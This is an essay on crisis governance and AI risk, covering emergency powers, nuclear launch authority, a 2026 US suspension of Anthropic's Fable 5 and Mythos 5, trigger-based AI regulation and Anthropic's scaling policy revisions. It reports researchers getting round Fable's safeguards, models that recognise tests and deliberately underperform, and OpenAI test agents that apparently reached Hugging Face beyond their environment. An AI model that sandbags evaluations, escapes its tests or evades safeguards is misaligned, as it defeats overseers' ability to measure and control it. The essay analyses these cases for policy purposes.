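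Being democratic is also different from being well run, since a country might hold excellent elections but have a poor health ministry. *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* (da Silva, Novaes and colleagues, 2023) used six measures of governance, only one of which covered the public's voice and its power to hold the government to account.

Sorsa and Kivikoski found mixed results on deaths across the early studies, but *The Economist* analysed epidemics over a longer period, from 1960 to February 2020, and found that democracies had lower death rates on average. Democracies also tend to be richer, though, and richer countries can spend more on hospitals under any kind of government.

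Trust could explain some of the differences between countries with similar political systems, because lockdowns and vaccines work only if people cooperate. Sawhill blames distrust of experts for the United States having the most pandemic deaths per person among large, wealthy countries. Most of the others are also democracies, so democracy alone cannot explain why the United States did worse. The comparison does not prove that distrust was the cause, since the countries also differed in their health systems and in how healthy people were before the pandemic.

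### Famine and hidden hunger

The best-known argument that democracy prevents disasters comes from the economist Amartya Sen, whom Porter and Gibbons cite. He wrote in 1999 that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Journalists report that people are starving, and a government that ignores the starvation may lose the next election. Sen contrasted this with the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961, which he estimated killed nearly 30 million people. The government kept its failed policies for three years, with no opposition party or free newspapers to challenge them.

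Elections give politicians a strong reason to prevent famine, because it is easy to see, quickly angers voters, and is fairly cheap to stop with food or paid work. Cremer and Kemp also cite Sen's finding, but add that democracies have not prevented malnutrition, which kills more slowly and gets less news coverage, and so puts much less pressure on politicians.

Until a catastrophe happens, existential risks resemble malnutrition in this respect. No one has yet been harmed, and a government that spends money on prevention cannot point to the people it has saved. Sen's argument therefore gives some reason to expect democracies to respond well once a catastrophe has visible victims, but much less reason to expect them to prevent one whose victims appear only when it is too late. Near misses and smaller disasters could help if a free press reports them and voters understand what they mean.

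### From ordinary disasters to existential ones

Ordinary disasters test some of the same abilities as existential risks. A country that hides an influenza outbreak will probably hide an accident with an engineered virus, and a health ministry that cannot distribute masks is unlikely to manage a harder task. Ordinary disasters are a less reliable guide where governments learned by watching one another. In March 2020, a hesitant democracy could follow a neighbour that had already closed its schools. In a faster emergency there might be no neighbour to copy, and slow deliberation could do more harm than it did then.

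National averages can also be misleading when one country can cause a catastrophe for all. Suppose ten countries have laboratories that could release a civilisation-ending virus, and the annual probability of a release is 0.1 per cent in nine of them and 5 per cent in the tenth. The combined probability is about 5.9 per cent a year. Eliminating the risk in the nine safer countries would reduce it only to 5 per cent, while cutting the tenth's risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

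Even if democracies were safer on average, one badly governed country, democratic or not, could account for most of the danger. New political systems should therefore be tried in cities or small countries without dangerous laboratories, where they would pose little risk to anyone else. A failed experiment in a country with nuclear weapons might harm people who never agreed to it.

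## Should anyone be able to act alone in an emergency?

Most countries already have a legal way to decide faster in a crisis. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually shift power from legislators and judges to the executive and restrict some civil rights. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared a state of emergency.

A single official can act without waiting for a quorum, cannot deadlock, and can keep a plan secret until it takes effect. Everyone also knows whom to blame afterwards. Naming that official in advance avoids the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone acts mistakenly rises with the number of people who can act alone. But no colleague can then block the official's mistakes.

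Whether an official should wait for a colleague's opinion depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose a warning is as likely to be false as real, the harm from a real danger doubles every three days, and reviewers can tell whether the warning is real. During a two-day review, the harm from a real danger grows by 59 per cent. Waiting is then worthwhile only if acting on a false warning would do more than 59 per cent as much harm as a real danger would do if officials acted at once. With a twelve-hour review, the threshold falls to 12 per cent.

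Officials do not need to wait for approval if an action is easy to undo, like closing a market, but reviewers cannot reverse a nuclear launch.

### Roman dictators and modern presidents

*The Emergency Constitution*, by the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2004), draws partly on the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was serious. The dictator commanded the army and the police and had the power of life and death. But he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war.

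A Roman dictator's term lasted at most six months, and nobody could renew it. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and according to Ackerman none of them overstayed or used his powers to name a successor. The rule held only while Rome's politicians respected it. Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the title without the six-month limit, and Caesar became dictator for life.

Ackerman doubts that a modern country would want to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis began. Most constitutions therefore give the extra powers to whoever is already in charge. This removes a safeguard the Romans had, since the person who declared an emergency in Rome gained nothing from it. Article 16 of the French constitution goes furthest, letting the president decide whether the threat is grave enough, what measures it requires and when it has ended. Only Charles de Gaulle has used it,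 against an attempted military coup in Algeria in 1961, and he kept the emergency powers for months after the coup had failed.

American law makes an emergency easier to continue than to end. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end it by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him. For more than forty years, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

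### Can the law restrain a president in a crisis?

In *The Executive Unbound*, written after the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legislators and judges lack the information and speed to control an executive in a crisis. In their account, Congress hands over broad powers, courts defer, and statutes meant to bind the president fail to do so. Posner and Vermeule think the main constraint is political. Presidents need public support, and to earn trust they may limit their own freedom to act, for instance by appointing officials from the other party or explaining their decisions openly.

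In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations of emergency unlawful, about 13 per cent. Governments were more likely to break the rules over political turmoil than over natural disasters, and autocracies did so more often than democracies. Most declarations were therefore lawful, but complying with a constitution is easy where it permits nearly everything.

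Political restraint has its own weaknesses. Voters cannot punish a decision they do not know about, and they usually have to wait for the next election. A president in a final term has less to fear from them. The problem is worse for existential risks, because voters cannot punish a mistake that causes extinction. Posner and Vermeule's account is plausible for the first days of a crisis, when nobody outside the executive knows enough to object, but it is less convincing after a month, when legislators have had time to read the evidence.

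Ackerman shares some of their scepticism. He thinks a careful legal definition of "emergency" will not stop a determined president, because a clever lawyer will always be willing to stretch it. He would make the president keep coming back for approval, with a larger majority required each time.

| Stage of the emergency | Support needed | Votes in a chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks at most if the legislature is not in session | None | 0 |
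| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 70 |
| Each further two months | 80 per cent | 80 |

After six or seven months, 21 opponents in a chamber of 100 could therefore end the emergency. Ackerman expects the later votes to influence the president from the start, since a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. The timetable also helps legislators who dislike the emergency but are afraid to look weak. They can vote for it twice while the public is frightened and then vote against renewing it.

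He offers a rough test of whether enough of them would. The Congress that passed the Patriot Act by a huge margin included 115 House members who had voted with the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for individual rights, on at least 80 per cent of the issues it scored. At the last stage, 88 opponents would be enough.

These votes would mean little if the executive controlled all the information, and needing opposition support gives the executive an extra reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair of each committee, and the governing party would pick the one it found least objectionable. The executive would have to show the committees every document immediately, and the committees would decide how much to publish. After the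 emergency, another body led by the opposition would have a year to report on how the government had used its powers.

South Africa has a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three months by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman welcomed this as the first rule of its kind but worried that 60 per cent was too low. At the time, the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency alone.

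A bigger gap in the rule appeared in 2020, when the government responded to COVID-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend it one month at a time, and it lasted about two years without a 60 per cent vote. Strict rules for declared emergencies give officials a reason to look for another law that grants similar powers.

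Ackerman designed his system for terrorism, which he thought could kill huge numbers of people but would not destroy the state. He thought governments would be tempted to take too much power for too long, so he wanted a state of emergency to become steadily harder to extend. He accepts that almost unlimited powers may be a plausible response to an "existential" threat, by which he means a threat to the government's survival, not humanity's.

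The timetable suits existential risks less well because it rests on the assumption that ending the emergency is the safe choice. Suppose a government has shut down a dangerous kind of AI system and the danger is still there eight months later. Companies that want to restart it would need the support of only 21 senators to end the shutdown. If Congress had meanwhile made the shutdown an ordinary law, they would need at least a majority to repeal it. For a lasting danger, Ackerman's system is best seen as a way to gain about six months to write such a law.

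### What emergency powers did in natural disasters

In *Emergencies*, the study of disaster deaths that Cremer and Kemp cite, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) focused on natural disasters because governments cannot cause an earthquake to gain power, although they can exploit one. In the early 1930s, Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane to impose martial law and emergency taxes on the Dominican Republic and then ruled it for three decades.

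Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three measure how easy it is to declare an emergency: who can do so, who must agree, and on what grounds. The other three measure the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared these scores with deaths from natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, using up to 1,511 country-years from up to 122 countries. They included only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand, and adjusted for the number of people each disaster affected, income, geography and type of government.

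Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare, especially after severe disasters. They had not expected the result on deaths. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. They repeated the finding in a 2024 book chapter, *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*.

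Weak institutions could explain part of this correlation, because a country that has them may have both a powerful president and buildings that collapse easily. Many earthquake victims also die before anyone can declare an emergency, so no constitutional power could have saved them. Adjusting for the number of people affected is also a problem, because a good response may reduce that number as well as the number of deaths.

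Most of the powers in the index also have little to do with rescue. Dissolving parliament doesn't help rescue anyone, and censorship may slow the response by hiding where people need help. The study is therefore good evidence against giving an executive a long list of powers, but much weaker evidence against letting one official send rescue boats immediately. It also found that presidential democracies lost fewer lives than parliamentary ones, so having one person in charge may even have helped.

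### Nuclear launch authority

The decision to launch nuclear weapons has the shortest deadline and is the hardest to reverse. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. To order a launch, an American president reads out a code that proves his identity. Officers check that the order comes from him, but nobody else has to agree with it. The crews who fire the missiles, however, need at least two officers to act together.

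The political scientist Peter Feaver described this problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order and never to go off without one, and measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from the president stops a rogue officer, but it could also prevent retaliation if the president is dead. Giving commanders the codes in advance would allow them to retaliate, but a rogue officer could then use the codes too. Neither arrangement protects against a president who gives a valid order by mistake.

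False warnings have been common enough to make such a mistake possible. In November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. A faulty computer chip produced more false warnings the following June. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false. In January 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

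Somebody recognised each false warning as an error within minutes. This record offers limited reassurance, because a large nuclear war might have left nobody to compile it. The danger of acting on a warning also depends on how rare real attacks are. If the annual probability of a real attack were 0.1 per cent and that of a convincing false warning 1 per cent, about ten out of every eleven warnings would be false.

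Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and that countries should get rid of them. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a conventional war also needs large numbers of soldiers and citizens, who can refuse to take part. Nuclear weapons let one person kill millions without the consent of any of these groups. One can accept this description but reject her conclusion, because a democracy that disarmed alone would still face other countries' missiles. Her objection is hardest to answer when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because no missile is on its way and there is usually time to ask others for their consent.

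Several proposals would limit a US president's power to order a nuclear strike alone. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have introduced repeatedly would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), would have the defence secretary certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would instead require agreement from the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. One advantage is that a president who can dismiss a defence secretary for refusing cannot dismiss the Speaker.

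Requiring a second person to approve a nuclear launch would do little to catch a false alarm from a faulty sensor, because both people would see the same warning. It would work much better against a president who was drunk, confused or enraged, since the second person probably wouldn't be. The main argument against the requirement is that an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off the second person. Naming substitutes would reduce that risk, as do submarine missiles, which can retaliate hours or days after an attack. Deciding within minutes matters mainly for land-based missiles that an incoming strike might destroy.

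None of these proposals has become law, and in 2026 the president can still order a nuclear launch alone. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but this is a weaker check than requiring a second official's approval, because an officer may have only minutes to decide whether the order is illegal.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government showed that one official could also switch off an AI model within hours. On 9 June Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on computer security.

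Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got round Fable's safeguards and made the model identify weaknesses in software. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about this, including the treasury secretary. At 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

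The company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone, and both models were down worldwide by midnight, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. The shutdown came three days after the release and less than seven hours after the letter.

The order relied on export control law. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, the Commerce Department often tells a company by private letter that it now needs a licence, for example to sell chip-making equipment to certain Chinese buyers. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had never used one so broadly before.

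Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis for Lutnick's order doubtful. The rule he cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the order covered all foreigners. It is also unclear whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order was at least legally plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

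Many people objected, but none of them could suspend the order quickly. Anthropic could appeal within the Commerce Department to an official who works under Lutnick. It could also sue, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show the judge classified evidence without letting the other side see it. In the meantime, disobeying the order carried criminal penalties. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption, and Trump refused.

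On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Lieu, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. The Next Web (2026) reported that a legal-technology company that used the models sued on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access was restored, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

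Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards.

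The benefit of acting quickly depends on how dangerous the technique was, which the two sides dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused officials' earlier request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

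Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and it supplied most of the published technical detail. But a group of outside security experts also told the government that other models had similar abilities. If they are right, the order did very little to stop attackers, who could use those models instead, and it took a useful tool away from people defending their systems. If Sacks is right, Lutnick closed a serious gap three days after it opened. That would be impressive next to OpenAI, where the decision to stop the tests came 22 days after the alert of 27 June.

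But the same power would not have helped much in the OpenAI case, because an export rule restricts foreign users and OpenAI's agents were running inside the company's own tests. The power also would not work on a model that people have already downloaded. Lutnick could stop Fable 5 within hours because every user depended on servers that Anthropic controlled.

Even if the government's account is accurate, it is hard to see why nobody outside the department had to review the evidence for 18 days. One official imposed the order, set the conditions for lifting it and then lifted it. Under Ackerman's timetable, the order would have lapsed after a week, or two at most, unless Congress voted to extend it. Legislators are poorly equipped to judge a hacking technique, so a small technical panel with security clearance would be a better first reviewer. If the panel had found a false alarm and reported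 it within three days, users would have lost three days instead of 18. The order could have stayed in force throughout if the danger was real.

The rules would need to say what happens to an order if the panel has not yet decided. If the order lapses whenever the panel is late, a slow review could put a dangerous model back in use. If it continues until the panel objects, the government can keep it in force by withholding evidence. It would be better for the order to lapse if officials fail to hand over their evidence within a day, and otherwise to last until a fixed deadline for the panel's decision.

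A panel could also have investigated the suspicion that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, the two were still in court over it, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves abuse of power, but reviewers could have asked for the same test on rival models to see whether the government's reasons applied only to Anthropic.

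Once officials have shown that they can issue such an order, a request may be enough. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). A review panel that examines only formal orders would never have seen that request, so companies should have to report informal requests to the panel too.

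## Can rules set in advance give both speed and checks?

A government can save time in an emergency by debating its response beforehand. A pre-set trigger is a threshold that starts a specified action as soon as a measurement crosses it. Legislators, experts or a citizens' assembly can spend months choosing the threshold and the action. In the emergency, officials only have to check the measurement and carry out the plan.

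Rules set in advance let people deliberate and authorise action before an emergency, but they don't speed up detection, reporting or execution, so they would have saved little time in the imaginary city with the new disease. At OpenAI they could have saved weeks. A rule could have required any test to stop after an alert like the one staff dismissed on 27 June, until someone outside the team had explained the alert. That would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, though harmless alerts would have stopped other tests too.

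A published trigger can also restrain the officials who use it. If the Commerce Department had announced which test results would lead it to suspend a model, Anthropic could have run the tests before it released Fable 5. Lutnick would have had to explain any decision not to suspend a rival model with the same results.

### Capital rules for AI

Mehta bases a system of triggers for AI on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks must hold more capital, money from their shareholders that can absorb losses, against riskier assets. In Mehta's version, riskier AI systems would require more testing and tighter controls. The triggers would apply first to models that companies use internally, as OpenAI was using its agents, because these are often the most capable models and few laws cover them.

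The first part of the system gets warnings to people who can act on them. Mehta's government coordinator, or clearing house, would take reports from companies, outside researchers and government evaluators. The reports would cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches, signs that a model was escaping control, and faults such as hidden backdoors. The clearing house would rank the reports by severity and pass them to four working groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would prepare its responses in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network or revoking people's access to it. Because it would receive reports from every company, the clearing house could also notice when the same trick defeated the safeguards at two of them.

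The second part sets safety buffers, which are controls that tighten as the measured risk rises. The main measurement is a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model, measured in arithmetic operations. *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

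Mehta's example is a research agent with a *C* of 3 × 10^26, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15. Its compute at risk is 3.15 × 10^25, below the 5 × 10^25 at which the strictest tier begins. If the company connects the agent to more of its systems and *R* rises to 0.25, the compute at risk rises to 5.25 × 10^25. This puts the agent in the strictest tier, although the model itself has not changed. The agent then needs at least 1,000 weighted hours of safety testing and a robustness score of at least 0.75.

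The weight given to each hour of testing depends on the testers' independence and their access to the model. An hour by the company's own team counts as 0.3 hours because the team is not independent, and an hour by a government institute that can only send the model queries counts as 0.4 because its access is so limited. The agent's 1,680 hours of testing count as 588 weighted hours. To reach 1,000, the company would need about 1,370 more hours from its own team, or 412 from a fully independent team with full access.

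The robustness score measures how consistently a model keeps to its safety rules under hostile prompts and during long tasks. The agent scores 0.62. Since it fails both requirements, the company would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to shared code until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

If a company reveals too little for evaluators to determine *A* or *R*, the evaluators use the top of the plausible range. In the original example, this means an *A* of 0.85 and an *R* of 0.25, which give 6.4 × 10^25. Mehta attributes the strict result to the company's incomplete account of the agent's tools, which affects *A*. But the uncertainty about *R* matters more, because with *R* at 0.15, even an *A* of 0.85 would give only 3.8 × 10^25.

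All these thresholds and weights are illustrative, and nobody has tried the system. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot first, since no American agency has the authority to make companies report.

### Averages, alarms and discretion

The ordinary controls would follow averages taken over weeks to a few quarters, so a company would gain little by looking safe on the day of a test. But averages react late to sudden jumps. If a model's monthly scores are 2, 2 and 8 and the limit is 5, the three-month average is only 4. Mehta therefore adds triggers that tighten the controls at once if a model crosses a declared threshold on a test for a dangerous capability, whatever the average.

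Controls would also tighten across the industry when AI was advancing quickly, and relax when it slowed. Officials would use an index of the pace of progress to guide these changes, much as bank regulators watch whether lending is growing unusually fast compared with the economy. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly and give their reasons, but they would make the final decision, an approach Mehta calls "guided discretion".

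Mehta thinks rules that relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government. Mehta may be right about the politics, but a delay in releasing the next model does not make a dangerous existing model any safer.

The measurements also involve discretion. Someone has to decide whether an agent's autonomy is 0.55 or 0.85, and in the example that choice can determine the tier.

### How triggers fail

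Banks learned to make their assets look less risky by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models, so the Basel rules now set a floor. If the standard method produces a risk figure of 100 and the bank's own model produces 50, the bank must use at least 72.5. Mehta would similarly give evaluators standard tables for autonomy and reach, make companies disclose both their own figure and the standard one, and allow outside audits.

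The formula has a weakness that audits would not fix. *A* is relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so a rival's launch can lower it. If a new system is twice as autonomous as any before it, the research agent's *A* falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute at risk halves. Even the cautious estimate drops from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25, well below the strictest tier, although the agent is just as dangerous as before. Measuring autonomy on a fixed scale would avoid this.

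A model's reach can also change before anyone notices. A model confined to a test environment has an *R* close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for very capable models and would recalculate the score whenever their reach changed. But OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had reached Hugging Face, so a trigger that depended on detecting that change would have been delayed at least as long.

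Test results can also be wrong. Mehta cites research showing that some advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. Their results then look the same as a harmless model's, however many times the test is repeated. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) warned that a future model might conceal its abilities in this way.

The most serious gap is danger that nobody thought to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify how their systems might fail, but general-purpose AI in open-ended settings has too many possible failures to list. Few lists would have included agents turning a German wiki into a message board. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting categories at least once a year and adding urgent ones sooner, but somebody has to notice the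 new danger first. Even an institution with good triggers therefore needs someone with the power to act when nothing on the list has happened.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish triggers for its own frontier models, in September 2023, and eleven others have since adopted similar policies. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It committed to pausing training or delaying release if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

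Anthropic's policy allowed for a model's growth between tests. The company would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the compute at which the danger began. If the danger began at 60 units, for example, the warning level would be 10. A model just below 10 units would pass, but it would be tested again before it reached 40, still below 60.

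The company's response to an alarm depended on what it found. If the next level's safeguards were ready, staff would switch them on and continue. Otherwise they would stop training and investigate. They could write a better test if the alarm had been too cautious, but if the danger was close, they could not resume training until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, they would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

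This trigger led Anthropic to activate the third-level safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. By then it had already begun to revise the rules. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July records eight revisions in less than three years. The table lists those that most affected the triggers and the promise to pause.

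| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates; allowed six months between some tests instead of three |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the third level's security standard |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Dropped the general promise to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that the company could still choose to pause |
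| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

Some of these changes corrected real faults. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year one round of tests was three days late and that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The original rule relied on that margin, but Anthropic's methods could not predict it with any confidence.

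Other changes came at times that were convenient for Anthropic. It narrowed the third level's security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. On 10 February 2026, it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

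The timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the thresholds to avoid them. The company said it made the security change because attackers were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its filters than by stealing it. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. But an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from an evasion when the same company writes the rule, runs the test and approves the change.

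### The case for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) said when it released version 3.0 that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result was unlikely to do so.

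Anthropic also thought it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, but its main argument was about competition. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Whether that makes a pause harmful depends on how the others respond. Suppose three companies each add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from 3 points to 2, unless the pause makes the other two more dangerous. Each one's share would have to rise from 1 point to more than 1.5 for the pause to increase the total. This could happen if the careful company's research was protecting everyone, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of this effect.

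The first version explicitly rejected the argument that a model could be acceptable because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the promise to pause had been conditional for more than a year before version 3.0 removed it.

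Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises the same if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show its models are safe, but has not yet matched them itself. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose risks anyway.

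In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say the change at first alarmed them. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admits high risk while defending a release would attract much less attention. They feared that other companies would weaken their own promises, and noted that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work. They added that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

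Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the update more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could lead to expensive safeguards or a halt. The existing safeguards stayed in place, and the new reports cover some models the company uses only internally.

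Candour is probably better than a false promise, but that is a weak defence of triggers that companies write for themselves. The stronger the response a trigger requires, the more a company gains by questioning the measurement or changing the rule, and the most dangerous models will require the strongest responses.

### Who may change the rule?

A statute would deal with Anthropic's main objection, because it could bind all the competitors within a country. A company's board also could not vote to amend the statute. But international competition would remain, and the tests would still be ambiguous.

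Existing laws make little use of this advantage. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Jackson and colleagues observe that both SB 53 and the AI Act leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. A company may therefore be legally required to publish a policy but still choose many of its thresholds.

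Writing exact thresholds into a statute would make them harder to weaken but also harder to fix. Anthropic's board could decide to replace the company's sixfold margin, which couldn't be measured, but if the margin had been set in statute, Congress would have had to amend the law. Legislators could let an agency set the numbers, but the numbers would then be open to political pressure. Mehta notes that the council that selects American financial firms for stricter supervision tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed reversing part of that change in 2026.

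Requiring more procedure to relax a safety rule than to tighten it suits triggers well. A law could let a company adopt a stricter test immediately but require six months' notice and an outside panel's approval for a weaker one. An overcautious trigger would then stay in force for at least six months, which would hurt a developer that really was falling behind a reckless rival. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have argued in February 2026 that competition made its promise unwise, but it would have had to convince the panel before the promise lapsed.

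## Can a public regulator be fast and independent?

A statute can set a safety threshold, but Congress cannot amend the law each time a test becomes outdated, so legislators usually leave that work to an expert agency. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared the decision to delegate with a company's decision to make a part or buy it. Congress can write detailed rules itself, which takes time and knowledge it may lack, or it can delegate and accept that officials will sometimes do things it dislikes. Delegation is most attractive on technical subjects, where legislators know least.

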